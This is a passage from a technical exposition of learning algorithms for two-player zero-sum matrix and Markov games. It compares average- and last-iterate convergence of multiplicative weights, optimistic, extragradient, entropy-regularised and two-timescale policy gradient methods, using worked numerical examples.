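Now let x′ be an equilibrium policy x*. The corresponding identity holds for the minimiser with y*. If the equilibrium is interior, meaning that both players use all their actions, then x*ᵀMy_t and x_tᵀMy* both equal the value of the game, and they cancel when we add the two identities. Only the logarithms of the two normalising constants remain. Because the exponential function is convex, the maximiser's logarithm is at least η·x_tᵀMy_t and the minimiser's is at least −η·x_tᵀMy_t. The total KL divergence from equilibrium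 therefore never falls, and it rises whenever either player's actions have different expected payoffs.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves this movement away from equilibrium and towards the boundary. It persists when the players use different or decreasing step sizes, and for a wider family of learning rules. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how the policies fluctuate erratically near the boundary. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that a sampled version of the update also converges to the boundary.

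The example game shows the drift. With future play fixed at its equilibrium value, the matrix game in the live state has payoffs of 1.382 for a match on H, 1 for a match on T and 0.382 for a mismatch, and both players' equilibrium probability of H is 0.382. Suppose both start at one half and use η = 1, a large step that makes the movement visible quickly. The first update lowers the duality gap from 0.191 to 0.173, but the total KL divergence from equilibrium rises from 0.056 to 0.065. After 20 updates, the maximiser picks H with probability 0.816 and the minimiser with probability 0.548. The KL divergence is now 0.52 and the gap is 0.435, more than twice its starting value.

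### Averages and last iterates

Over the same 20 rounds, the maximiser's average probability of H was 0.376 and the minimiser's was 0.428. This pair of averages has a gap of only 0.052 because of how the update works. Each step changes the maximiser's log-odds of H by 1.618η times the minimiser's current probability of H minus 0.382. After 20 steps these log-odds are 1.49, so the minimiser's average must lie within 1.49/(1.618 × 20) = 0.046 of 0.382. The average can stay far from equilibrium only if the log-odds grow in proportion to time.

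The general argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single policy against the opponent's actual play. When we add the two players' regrets, the payoffs they actually received cancel, leaving T times the duality gap of their average policies after T rounds. This sum, which *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (2026) calls the social regret, therefore controls how fast the average policies converge.

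The KL identity also gives a bound on the regret of multiplicative weights. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, log Z_t is at most η·x_tᵀMy_t + η²/8. Summing over T rounds from a uniform start gives a regret of at most log A/η + ηT/8, which is √(T·log A/2) for the best choice of η. The gap of the average policies therefore falls as 1/√T, a rate that Cen and colleagues credit to Freund and Schapire (1999). With two actions per player, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 13,900 rounds. This argument uses an upper bound on log Z_t to show that the averages converge, while Bailey and Piliouras use a lower bound on the same quantity to show that the policies themselves move outwards.

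An average-iterate guarantee applies to the average policy, and a last-iterate guarantee applies to the policy at the end of learning. The difference matters when deploying a single policy. In the game that pays 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, a maximiser who stops learning while picking H 98 per cent of the time can guarantee only 0.02, although its average policy may guarantee nearly 0.5. When policies fit in a small table, one can deploy the average instead. This is rarely practical for neural networks, because averaging the parameters of many networks does not average their policies, and storing every past network takes a lot of memory. The average also does not help if learning takes place during real play. As Zhang points out, a guarantee for averages does not imply that the policies actually played approach equilibrium.

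Averaging also works only under certain conditions. Gidel and colleagues prove that, on the payoff xy with unbounded x and y, the average diverges too if the players update simultaneously and converges only if they take turns. In a Markov game, averaging whole policies can fail because V is not bilinear in the two policies.

### Acting on a prediction

The drift comes from using a gradient that is out of date by the time the step ends. Suppose that each player could instead use the gradient at the point where both are about to arrive:

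x_new = x + η·y_new, y_new = y − η·x_new.

This implicit step, known as the proximal point method, divides the squared distance from equilibrium on the payoff xy by 1 + η², the same factor by which the ordinary step multiplies it. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.61 of its initial size in 100 steps. However, a player cannot normally carry out this step because it requires knowing the opponent's next move.

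The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, uses a trial step to estimate that move. Both players take an ordinary step, compute the gradients at the point they reach, then return to where they started and take the real step with those gradients. On the payoff xy, Gidel and colleagues show that each real step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance again falls to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

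The trial step requires a second gradient evaluation. An optimistic update avoids this by predicting the next gradient from the last two. If g_t is the current gradient and g_{t−1} the previous one, the prediction is g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}), so the player steps along 2g_t − g_{t−1}. When the gradient is turning, the correction g_t − g_{t−1} turns the step in the same direction, towards the inside of the circle. Started with one ordinary step, this method also brings the distance to 0.61 after 100 steps.

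Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods for Saddle Point Problems*, explain why the three results are so close. They prove that an extra-gradient or optimistic gradient step differs from the implicit step by less than order η², whereas an ordinary gradient step differs by order η², the size of the outward drift. For payoffs xᵀBy with a square invertible matrix B and unconstrained x and y, both methods converge geometrically. The rate depends on the condition number of BᵀB, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, so convergence takes longer in games that couple the players strongly in one direction and weakly in another.

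For probabilities, the same idea gives optimistic multiplicative weights:

x_{t+1}(a) ∝ x_t(a)·exp(η[2(My_t)(a) − (My_{t−1})(a)]),

with a minus sign in the exponent and the maximiser's policies in place of the minimiser's for y. In the example matrix game, with the same start and the same η = 1, 20 optimistic updates take the probabilities of H to 0.383 and 0.351. The gap is then 0.020, against 0.435 without the prediction.

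*Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) proved that optimism also speeds up the convergence of the averages. An optimistic player's regret grows with the squared errors of its predictions instead of with the number of rounds. Those errors are small when the opponent moves little, because payoffs change only as fast as the opponent's policy. The regret bound also has a negative term that grows with the player's own movement. If η is small enough, each player's negative term cancels the other's prediction errors when the two bounds are added. The sum of the two regrets then stays below a constant, and the gap of the averages is of order (log A + log B)/T. Reaching a gap of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 100 rounds, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1/√T. An earlier method achieved nearly the same rate, but it had to interleave the players'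 rounds on a careful schedule. Rakhlin and Sridharan's method needs no such coordination, and with adaptive steps each player still has regret of order √T, up to logarithms, against an arbitrary opponent.

Results about the last policy took longer. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges if the equilibrium is unique, but gave no rate. Later work found a geometric rate, again for a unique equilibrium, with constants that depend on the game. No rate can hold for all games, because the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this 2024 lower bound in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, and *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) notes that its hard example is a two-by-two game. The versions of optimism and extragradient that add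 gradients to probabilities have a uniform and tight last-iterate rate of 1/√T.

### The quantal response equilibrium

When both players receive the bonus for randomness, the game itself changes. On average the bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, H(x) = −Σ x(a)·log x(a), so the players solve

max over x, min over y of xᵀMy + τH(x) − τH(y).

For any τ > 0 the solution is unique, even if the original game has many equilibria. It is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to model players with imperfect knowledge of their payoffs. Its policies satisfy

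x_τ(a) ∝ exp((My_τ)(a)/τ), y_τ(b) ∝ exp(−(Mᵀx_τ)(b)/τ).

An action whose payoff to the maximiser is τ higher than another's is thus e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. Every action has positive probability, so the solution lies away from the boundary.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, combine this bonus with optimism. Each player keeps a main policy and a predicted policy, marked with a bar, and the two players actually play the predicted ones. The maximiser computes

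x̄_{t+1}(a) ∝ x_t(a)^(1−ητ)·exp(η(Mȳ_t)(a)),
x_{t+1}(a) ∝ x_t(a)^(1−ητ)·exp(η(Mȳ_{t+1})(a)).

The first line predicts the next policy from the latest payoffs, and the second repeats the step from the same starting point using the payoffs the players then observe. The minimiser does the same with the sign of η reversed inside the exponential. If η is no larger than either 1/(2τ + 2m) or 1/(4m), where m is the largest absolute payoff in the table, the total KL divergence from the quantal response equilibrium to the main policies after t steps is at most (1 − ητ)ᵗ times its initial value.

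A short calculation for the implicit version, which uses the opponent's actual next policy in place of a prediction, explains the factor 1 − ητ. Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting the equilibrium condition gives

log(x_{t+1}/x_τ) = (1 − ητ)·log(x_t/x_τ) + ηM(y_{t+1} − y_τ) + constant.

If we multiply this by x_{t+1} − x_τ, sum over the actions, and add the corresponding equation for the minimiser, the two terms containing M cancel because the game is zero-sum, and the constants vanish because probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the rest shows that the new KL divergence is at most 1 − ητ times the old one. The opponent's movement, which broke the one-learner proof, no longer appears. The optimistic prediction makes this argument work without knowledge of the future, up to errors that the limit on η controls.

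The guarantee applies to the last policy and does not require the equilibrium to be unique. It depends on the number of actions only through the logarithm of its logarithm. In the example matrix game, m is 1.382, so η can be 0.181. With τ = 0.1, the bound on the KL divergence then halves every 38 steps.

### What the bonus costs

The players converge to the wrong equilibrium, and the error grows with τ. In a Markov game the bonuses accumulate over the whole course of play. The 2022 paper by Cen and colleagues shows that a quantal response equilibrium has a duality gap in the original game of at most

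τ(log A + log B)/(1 − γ).

In the example Markov game with τ = 0.1, the exact solution of the regularised game has the maximiser picking H with probability 0.417 and the minimiser with probability 0.361. This pair has a true gap of 0.043, against a bound of 0.277. The two probabilities move in opposite directions from 0.382. The entropy bonus pulls each player towards one half, so the maximiser stays below one half only if H has a lower payoff than T, which requires the minimiser to pick H with probability below 0.382. The minimiser stays below one half only if H gives it a larger loss than T, which requires the maximiser to pick H with probability above 0.382. At τ = 0.01 the true gap falls to 0.0045 and the bound to 0.028.

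The bound is more demanding over long horizons. With ten actions per player and γ = 0.99, it is about 460τ, and payoffs can reach 100. If we want a gap of 1 and allow half of it for the bias, as Cen and colleagues do, then τ ≈ 0.0011. In a matrix game with payoffs up to 100, η can be at most 0.0025, so reducing the KL bound by a factor of e takes about 370,000 steps.

For matrix games, choosing τ in proportion to the target accuracy ε gives an ε-equilibrium after about m/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off for players who see only their own payoffs. With a higher τ, they converge faster, but to a slightly different equilibrium.

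### Regularisation without optimism

Entropy alone can stop the drift if the steps are small enough. The payoff xy again shows why. Give each player a bonus for staying near zero, so that the payoff becomes xy − τx²/2 + τy²/2, and let both take ordinary simultaneous steps. The squared distance from equilibrium is now multiplied by

(1 − ητ)² + η².

The bonus pulls inwards by an amount proportional to ητ, and rotation pushes outwards by an amount proportional to η². For small η the pull wins. The exact condition is η(1 + τ²) < 2τ, so for η = 0.1 any τ above about 0.0501 and below about 20 is enough. If τ equals η, the factor is the same as for extragradient, and the distance shrinks to 0.61 in 100 steps. (This example has no bias only because the bonus is centred on the equilibrium.)

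Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for matrix games. They call their method magnetic mirror descent, after the magnet, a reference policy towards which each update pulls. With a uniform magnet the maximiser's update is

x_new(a) ∝ [x(a)·exp(η(My)(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

This is the entropy-regularised natural gradient step for one learner, with a slightly smaller step size, and both players now apply it at once. If η is at most τ/m², the KL divergence from the quantal response equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step. The method needs no prediction, and each step takes one payoff evaluation and one policy update.

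The method converges without optimism, but the limit on η slows the guaranteed rate when τ is small. In the example matrix game at τ = 0.1, the largest allowed step size is 0.052, and the KL bound halves every 133 steps, compared with 38 with optimism. At τ = 0.01, it halves every 13,200 steps, compared with 383 with optimism. Because τ has to shrink with ε, the total number of steps grows as 1/ε² without optimism and as 1/ε with it.

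*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) applies plain mirror descent, again without optimism, to a game with a KL penalty for deviating from a reference policy, but its step size decreases as 1/t. The KL divergence of the last policy falls as 1/T. This schedule avoids a fixed ceiling on the step size but gives up geometric convergence.

With a fixed magnet and a fixed τ, the exploitability stays above zero however long the players learn. To reach an equilibrium of the original game, one can gradually lower τ or move the magnet behind the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tested both on small poker, dice and board games. The latest policies kept improving and did as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard solver for such games, though a refined version of that solver did best. These results are experimental, and *NashDreamer*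 (2026) still reports no known convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with either modification.

### Guarantees for every step

Players who use a fixed τ must also choose it based on the accuracy they want or the number of steps they plan, and the guarantee covers only the end of that run. Cai and colleagues argue that this notion of last-iterate convergence is too weak, since players could satisfy it by running any method with small regret for T − 1 steps and then playing their average strategy at step T. They ask for a bound that holds at every step. Letting τ decrease over time achieves this, but the best rate they cite for doing so is about T^(−1/4).

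One method reaches a rate of log d/T at every step, where d is the larger number of actions. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights in the background but plays the running average of the resulting policies. The background algorithm needs the payoffs against the opponent's latest background policy, but the player observes only the payoffs against the opponent's average. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover the missing ones by taking t times the payoffs observed in round t and subtracting t − 1 times those observed in round t − 1. Since the players play the averages, the background algorithm's fast average-iterate rate becomes a last-iterate rate.

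Players who see only the payoff of the action they picked cannot do this exactly. For this setting, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) replaces entropy with −Σ log x(a), which penalises small probabilities more strongly, and varies τ so that the players need not know the horizon.

The table compares the guarantees in matrix games when each player sees the exact payoff of each of its actions. Step counts omit logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the game.

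| Update | Published | Policy that converges | Steps to a duality gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1999 | Average | 1/ε² |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 2013 | Average | 1/ε |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | 2018 | Last, if the equilibrium is unique | No uniform bound |
| Entropy-regularised optimistic multiplicative weights | 2021 | Last, with τ set in advance | 1/ε |
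| Extragradient and optimistic gradient | 2022 | Last, at every step | 1/ε² |
| Magnetic mirror descent, uniform magnet | 2022 | Last, with τ set in advance | 1/ε² |
| Cai and colleagues' averaging method | 2025 | Last, at every step | 1/ε |

The 2025 method relies on payoffs being linear in the opponent's policy. They are linear within a single state when the value of future play is fixed, but the payoff V of a whole Markov game is not.

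## Unequal learning rates: one player learns slowly while the other responds

Because V is not linear in each player's policy, the first convergence theorems for policy gradients in Markov games relied on unequal learning rates rather than optimism or entropy. One player learns slowly, and the other adapts fast enough to stay close to a best response. Hoffman and Karp's procedure is the extreme case, in which one player computes an exact best response at every step.

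### The payoff curve of the example game

In the example game, let p be the maximiser's probability of H and q the minimiser's. A round pays pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average, and play ends with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Solving the equation for V with γ = 1/2 gives

V(p,q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / D, where D = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The expected discounted number of rounds is 2/D, so players who pick H more often prolong the game. The slope of V in the maximiser's own probability is

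∂V/∂p = 2(3q − 1 − q²) / D².

The numerator depends only on q and is zero at q = 0.382. When q is larger, the slope is positive and increases with p because D falls, so the maximiser's payoff is convex in p. Since V is symmetric in p and q, the minimiser has the mirror-image problem when p is below 0.382.

However, for any fixed q, the slope keeps the same sign as p moves, so a maximiser who follows it cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

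### Why averaging policies fails

In a matrix game, if neither player has any regret, their average policies form an equilibrium, but this does not hold in the example game. Suppose that over many episodes the maximiser always uses its equilibrium policy, p = 0.382, while the minimiser plays "always H" in 27.6 per cent of the episodes and "always T" in the rest. Every episode has an expected payoff of 0.764, because the maximiser's equilibrium policy earns the same against either action. Neither player could have done better with a fixed policy over the whole run, so both regrets are zero. Yet the minimiser's average policy picks H with probability 0.276, and a maximiser who always picks T earns 0.840 against it.

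The averages are wrong because the episodes differ in length. Episodes in which the minimiser always picks H last 2 discounted rounds on average, compared with 1.24 for the others. Weighted by length, the minimiser picks H in 38.2 per cent of rounds, which is its equilibrium probability. But the correct weights depend on the maximiser's policy, so a minimiser who cannot see that policy cannot compute them in advance.

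### Gradient domination

A weaker property than concavity still holds. In the example, for any two probabilities p and p′,

V(p′,q) − V(p,q) = (p′ − p) · ∂V/∂p · D(p)/D(p′),

with the slope taken at p. The last factor compares the number of rounds under the two policies. Since D lies between 1 and 2, the true gain from switching is at most twice the gain that the slope predicts. The minimiser's payoffs obey the same rule, and the factor of 2 can occur. If both players always pick T, the payoff is 1, and the slope predicts that the minimiser would save 0.5 by switching to always H. It would actually save 1.

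This property is called gradient domination. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for every Markov game in which play stops with probability at least ζ in each round:

max over x′ of V(x′,y) − V(x,y) ≤ (C/ζ) · max over x̄ of ⟨∇ₓV(x,y), x̄ − x⟩.

The right side contains the largest gain that the gradient predicts. The coefficient C measures how much more often a best response visits some state than the starting distribution does. The example has C = 1 and ζ = 1/2, which again gives the factor of 2. The condition is two-sided because the corresponding inequality holds for the minimiser when x is fixed. So if the gradient predicts no gain for either player, the pair is an equilibrium.

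Gradient domination does not imply that gradient steps reach such a pair. Suppose both players in the example follow their slopes in very small steps of equal size. The maximiser raises p when q is above 0.382 and lowers it otherwise, while the minimiser lowers q when p is above 0.382 and raises it otherwise. The sum G(p) + G(q), where G(p) = 3p²/2 − p − p³/3, stays constant along the path, so the path is a closed loop. If both probabilities start at one half, they cycle between 0.222 and 0.550. Larger steps make them drift outwards, as on the payoff xy.

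### One player solves its whole problem at every step

The simplest remedy is to let one player finish learning before the other moves. Daskalakis and colleagues trace this idea to a 1990 result by Condon on a class of turn-based games. If both players run policy iteration independently, or both compute best responses, they may cycle. They converge if one runs policy iteration while the other computes a best response each time.

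*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves a result of this kind for policy gradients. In a linear-quadratic game the state is a vector s, and the minimiser and maximiser pick vectors u and v. The next state is As + Bu + Cv, and the cost in each round is sᵀQs + uᵀRᵤu − vᵀRᵥv. Engineers use such games to design controllers that withstand worst-case disturbances. The equilibrium policies are linear, u = −Ks and v = −Ls, so the players search over the matrices K and L.

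In a one-dimensional game where every coefficient is 1 except Rᵥ = 5, the equilibrium is K = 0.725 and L = −0.145. In each round the minimiser cancels 72.5 per cent of the state and the maximiser adds back 14.5 per cent, so the state shrinks to 42 per cent of its size. Against this maximiser, a minimiser with K at or below 0.145 would not shrink the state and the total cost would be infinite, so a learning method has to avoid such policies at every step.

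The cost is generally neither convex in K nor concave in L, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a stationary point is the equilibrium under certain conditions, including that starting states vary in every direction. In their nested method, the minimiser first solves its own problem for the current L, using gradient steps that converge at a geometric rate. The maximiser then takes one step on L, and a projection keeps L in a region where the minimiser can always stabilise the system. They gave the outer loop to the maximiser because they knew of no equally simple safeguard for K.

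One version uses natural gradients in both loops. The ordinary gradient in K is a product whose last factor is Σ, the accumulated covariance of the visited states. The natural gradient multiplies by Σ⁻¹, which cancels this factor just as the visitation frequency d(s) cancelled in the tabular case. From any allowed starting point, the average squared size of the outer gradient step falls as 1/t, where t is the number of outer steps. Near the equilibrium, the cost converges geometrically.

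These results depend on the players' costs being exactly opposed. Daskalakis and colleagues cite work by Mazumdar and colleagues showing that independent policy gradient can fail to converge even locally in general-sum linear-quadratic games.

### Two learning rates in the example

Giving the players different learning rates has nearly the same effect as a nested method, but neither player has to wait for the other to finish. Suppose the minimiser in the example moves 100 times as fast as the maximiser, again in very small steps. The quantity that stays constant is now 100·G(p) + G(q). Because q must stay between 0 and 1, G(q) can change only a little, so p can also move only a little.

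Both players start at one half. The minimiser almost immediately switches to always playing T, and the maximiser then lowers p until it reaches 0.382. From then on p stays between 0.342 and 0.423, and the maximiser's exploitability never exceeds 0.080. If the minimiser is 10,000 times as fast, this bound falls to 0.008. However, the minimiser's probability of H keeps swinging between 0 and 0.814, and when it is 0.814 a maximiser could earn 1.63 by always picking H.

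### Independent policy gradient

Daskalakis and colleagues turn this behaviour into a theorem for learners who have no model of the game. In each episode, both players choose a policy and play until the game stops. Each sees the states, its own actions and its own rewards, but never the opponent's actions, and may store only a constant number of past episodes and parameter vectors. The maximiser then updates

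x ← Proj[ x + ηₓ · R · Σ ∇log x(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where R is the episode's total reward, the sum runs over its rounds, and Proj returns the result to valid probabilities. The minimiser does the same with its own learning rate and a minus sign. The parameters here are the action probabilities themselves, before each player mixes in a small share of uniformly random actions. This exploration limits the variance of the gradient estimate, which would otherwise blow up when a player picks a rare action.

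The method uses ordinary policy gradients and has no critic. The paper leaves softmax policies, actor-critic methods and natural gradients to future work. It mentions an earlier two-timescale actor-critic method by Perolat and colleagues (2018), whose guarantee is asymptotic and covers only games that visit each state at most once.

For a target accuracy ε, the slow player's learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's rate is about 30,000 times smaller. The theorem also requires a positive stopping probability in every round and a finite C, and the players must agree beforehand on who learns slowly.

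The proof treats the slow player as if it were optimising its worst-case payoff alone. In the example, a slow maximiser's worst case is the smaller of 2p (against always H) and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) (against always T). This function peaks at a corner, p = 0.382, where the minimiser's best response switches. The gradient is undefined there, so the proof uses a smoothed version of the function, the Moreau envelope. If the fast player always best-responded, standard results for nonconvex optimisation would show that the smoothed function's gradient becomes small, and gradient domination would then imply that the slow player's policy is nearly optimal. The rest of the proof shows that the fast player's payoff stays close to that of a best response on average. This holds because the fast player's own gradient domination condition makes its steps effective, and the slow player changes too little between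 those steps to undo their progress.

The slow player's exploitability, averaged over all the policies it played, is at most ε in expectation. A policy drawn uniformly at random from those it played therefore meets the same bound in expectation. The theorem gives no guarantee for the slow player's last policy or for any of the fast player's policies.

The full statement in the paper's appendix gives the number of episodes as at most of order

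A^10.75 · S^1.25 · C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · ζ^48.5),

where A is the larger number of actions. The exponent of ε comes from the small steps, since the slow player needs about 1/(ε²ηₓ) of them. For the example game at ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁰ episodes before any constant factor. The paper made no attempt to optimise these exponents, so the result shows that a polynomial number of episodes is enough and gives little idea of how many a learner would actually need.

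Equal learning rates would remove the need to assign roles, but the usual proof technique for them fails here. The technique relies on the Minty condition, which requires that the joint gradient direction never points away from some fixed solution. Daskalakis and colleagues show that this condition fails even in a game with one state, and it also fails in the example. With u = p − 0.382 and v = q − 0.382, the component of the joint step towards the equilibrium has the sign of uv(v − u), which is negative whenever u > v > 0, however close the players are to equilibrium. Extragradient with equal rates still converged in the paper's experiments.

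### Adding entropy

The exponents fall sharply if both players also receive an entropy bonus. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, show that each player's squared gradient norm is then at least a constant times its shortfall from a best response. A small gradient step gains an amount proportional to the squared gradient norm, so each step removes a fixed fraction of the shortfall and convergence is geometric. Under plain gradient domination, the gain is only proportional to the squared shortfall, which gives a rate of 1/t even for a single learner.

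The constant is proportional to the temperature τ and to the square of the smallest action probability, so it vanishes as any action's probability approaches zero. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that every action probability in the regularised equilibrium is at least some positive constant that does not depend on τ. The example game meets this condition, but a game with one useless action does not, because the probability of that action tends to zero with τ. They call the assumption restrictive and probably an artefact of the proof, and their method converged on a game that violates it because its equilibrium is deterministic.

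At a fixed temperature τ, the slow player's step size can be at most of order τ², and each update removes a fraction of the error proportional to this step size times τ. A stage at temperature τ therefore takes of order 1/τ³ updates. If the players lower τ in stages until it is proportional to ε, the last stage takes most of the updates and the total is of order 1/ε³. A simpler version without stages lowers τ as k^(−1/3) and the slow player's step size as k^(−2/3), where k is the number of updates so far. Its current policies have an error of order k^(−1/3) at every k, which is a last-iterate guarantee.

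Both versions need exact gradients, so 1/ε³ is a number of updates and is not comparable with the 1/ε^12.5 episodes above. In a test with two states and two actions per player, the policies oscillated at first and converged smoothly after about 10,000 updates. Without entropy regularization, the last policies did not converge, and the averaged policies converged more slowly.

The two error measures behind these rates are the slow player's exploitability and how far the fast player falls short of a best response to the slow player's current policy. Together they do not bound the duality gap. In the example, both are zero whenever the maximiser plays p = 0.382, even if the minimiser always picks H and could lose 2. Holding τ fixed for longer solves this problem. The regularised equilibrium is unique and convergence to it is geometric, so both policies approach it with only an extra logarithmic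 factor. The regularised equilibrium's duality gap in the original game is proportional to τ.

### Noise across several timescales

When players estimate gradients from play, a natural choice is an actor-critic method with three learning rates, in which the critic adapts fastest, then the fast player, then the slow player. Zeng and Doan (2024), in *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, study coupled updates of this kind in general and show that the known guarantees get worse with each added level. The squared error depends on the step sizes, because each sample is noisy, and on the squared ratios of neighbouring step sizes, because each faster variable tracks a target that moves with the slower ones. With three levels, the step sizes that best balance these errors are of order 1/t, t^(−3/4) and t^(−1/2), from slowest to fastest. The squared error then falls only as t^(−1/2),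 compared with 1/t for a single level.

One remedy is to keep a running average of each variable's sampled update direction and move along that average. The average is less noisy than a single sample, so all the step sizes can shrink as 1/t, differing only by constant factors. The squared error then falls as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of levels.

The proof assumes that each level satisfies strong monotonicity, a condition similar to strong convexity, when the faster levels are at their solutions. In a regularised zero-sum Markov game, the critic satisfies this condition but the two players' gradients do not. Zeng and Doan believe the weaker condition from the entropy analysis would be enough, but they do not prove it, so the 1/t rate for these games remains a conjecture.

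### Convex Markov games

Some goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards from each round, such as spreading visits over many states or matching the frequencies with which an expert takes each action. A convex Markov game allows such goals by making the payoff a function of each player's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of every state and action. The payoff is concave in the maximiser's frequencies and convex in the minimiser's. Ordinary Markov games are the special case in which it is linear. In the example, V equals q times the discounted number of rounds in which the maximiser picks H, plus 1 − q times the discounted number in which it picks T, which is why weighting by rounds corrected the average.

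Most of these games have no value function for individual states, so there is no Bellman equation or standard critic. The players also cannot treat the frequencies as strategies in a matrix game, because the frequencies available to one player depend on the other's policy. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) prove that independent policy gradient methods still find an approximate equilibrium.

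They add a penalty, weighted by μ, on the squared frequencies of the fast player. The fast player then has a single best response, which changes continuously with the slow player's policy, so the slow player's worst case no longer has a corner. Without the penalty, the example's minimiser would jump from always H to always T as p passes 0.382. Where the smoothed worst case is nearly flat, the fast player is nearly best-responding to the slow one, and gradient domination implies that the slow player is nearly best-responding too, so the guarantee covers both players. The slow player cannot compute the penalty's effect on its own gradient without seeing the opponent's policy, but the resulting error is of order μ, which is proportional to ε.

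In the nested algorithm, the fast player takes many gradient steps for each step of the slow player, and the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε^5.5 iterations in total. In the alternating algorithm, the players take one step each in turn, and the total is on the order of 1/ε⁶. This number grows as κ²/ε², where κ is inversely proportional to μ², so setting μ proportional to ε gives 1/ε⁶. These figures count iterations, each of which averages over a batch of episodes that grows as ε shrinks. If the payoff is strongly concave in one player's frequencies and strongly convex in the other's, both algorithms need only on the order of log(1/ε) iterations, but ordinary Markov games do not meet this condition.

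Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both algorithms on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, where the state is the previous pair of moves. Exploitability fell to a small positive level set by μ, and a larger μ gave faster convergence to a worse policy. The nested algorithm progressed more steadily with 100 inner steps than with 10.

### Exploitation during learning

A slow learner faces an opponent that stays close to a best response, so it earns less than the game's value while it learns. Suppose the example's maximiser starts at always H with a step size of 0.001, against a minimiser that learns fast enough to play always T. The maximiser needs about 540 updates to reach 0.382, and during them it earns an average of 0.50 per episode, compared with the game's value of 0.764.

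Over a long enough run, this loss averages out. The theorem by Daskalakis and colleagues bounds the average exploitability, so the slow player's average payoff is at least the value of the game minus ε. This bound holds only if the opponent follows the prescribed fast updates, whereas the regret bounds for matrix games hold against any opponent. If one designer trains both players in a simulator, losses during training do not matter because only the final policies count.

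The fast player's lack of a guarantee also matters less in a simulator. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that one can run the method twice with the roles switched, which doubles the computation. Each player keeps a policy from the run in which it was slow, and since both policies have low exploitability, the pair has a small duality gap. Two independent players in a real contest have no reason to agree to this, because each would have to take a turn as the slow learner. The table shows which policies each result covers.

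| Result | Published | Policies with a guarantee | Cost at accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | 2021 | Slow player's, averaged over the run | 1/ε^12.5 episodes |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2022 | Slow player's last policy; fast player's only against it | 1/ε³ exact-gradient updates |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues, nested | 2025 | Both players', at the best iterate | 1/ε^5.5 iterations |
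| Kalogiannis and colleagues, alternating | 2025 | Both players', at the best iterate | 1/ε⁶ iterations |

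## The two-stage natural actor-critic and its sample complexity

In the methods of the previous section, one player has to learn slowly enough for the other to keep up. A two-stage method removes this requirement. In one stage, one player keeps its policy fixed while the other learns against it. In the other stage, the players solve a matrix game in every state, with the value of future play held fixed.

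Neither stage has to take gradient steps on the whole game's payoff V in both policies at once, a problem with no good general solution. Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that even finding a stationary point of a nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problem is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. The lecture also gives a two-variable function on which neither the last iterate nor the average iterate of extragradient converges. Policy iteration uses the structure of a Markov game, which such functions lack.

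### Why the naive version can cycle

For a single learner, policy iteration evaluates the current policy, picks the action in every state that is best under those values, and repeats. The payoff never falls. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed extending this to games. Their method uses a value estimate v to build a matrix game in every state, has both players adopt its equilibrium strategies, and takes the payoff of that pair as the next v. On the example game, starting from v = 0, this gives 0.8 and then 0.7640, and the true value is 0.7639.

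In other games it never settles, as van der Wal showed in 1978. A small game with one live state and γ = 3/4 is enough to see this. The maximiser either waits or makes a demand. If it waits, nobody pays and play continues. If it makes a demand, the minimiser either pays 0.5 and continues or pays 1 and ends the game. When v is the value of the live state, the matrix game is:

| | minimiser pays 0.5 and continues | minimiser pays 1 and ends |
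|---|---|---|
| maximiser waits | 0.75v | 0.75v |
| maximiser demands | 0.5 + 0.75v | 1 |

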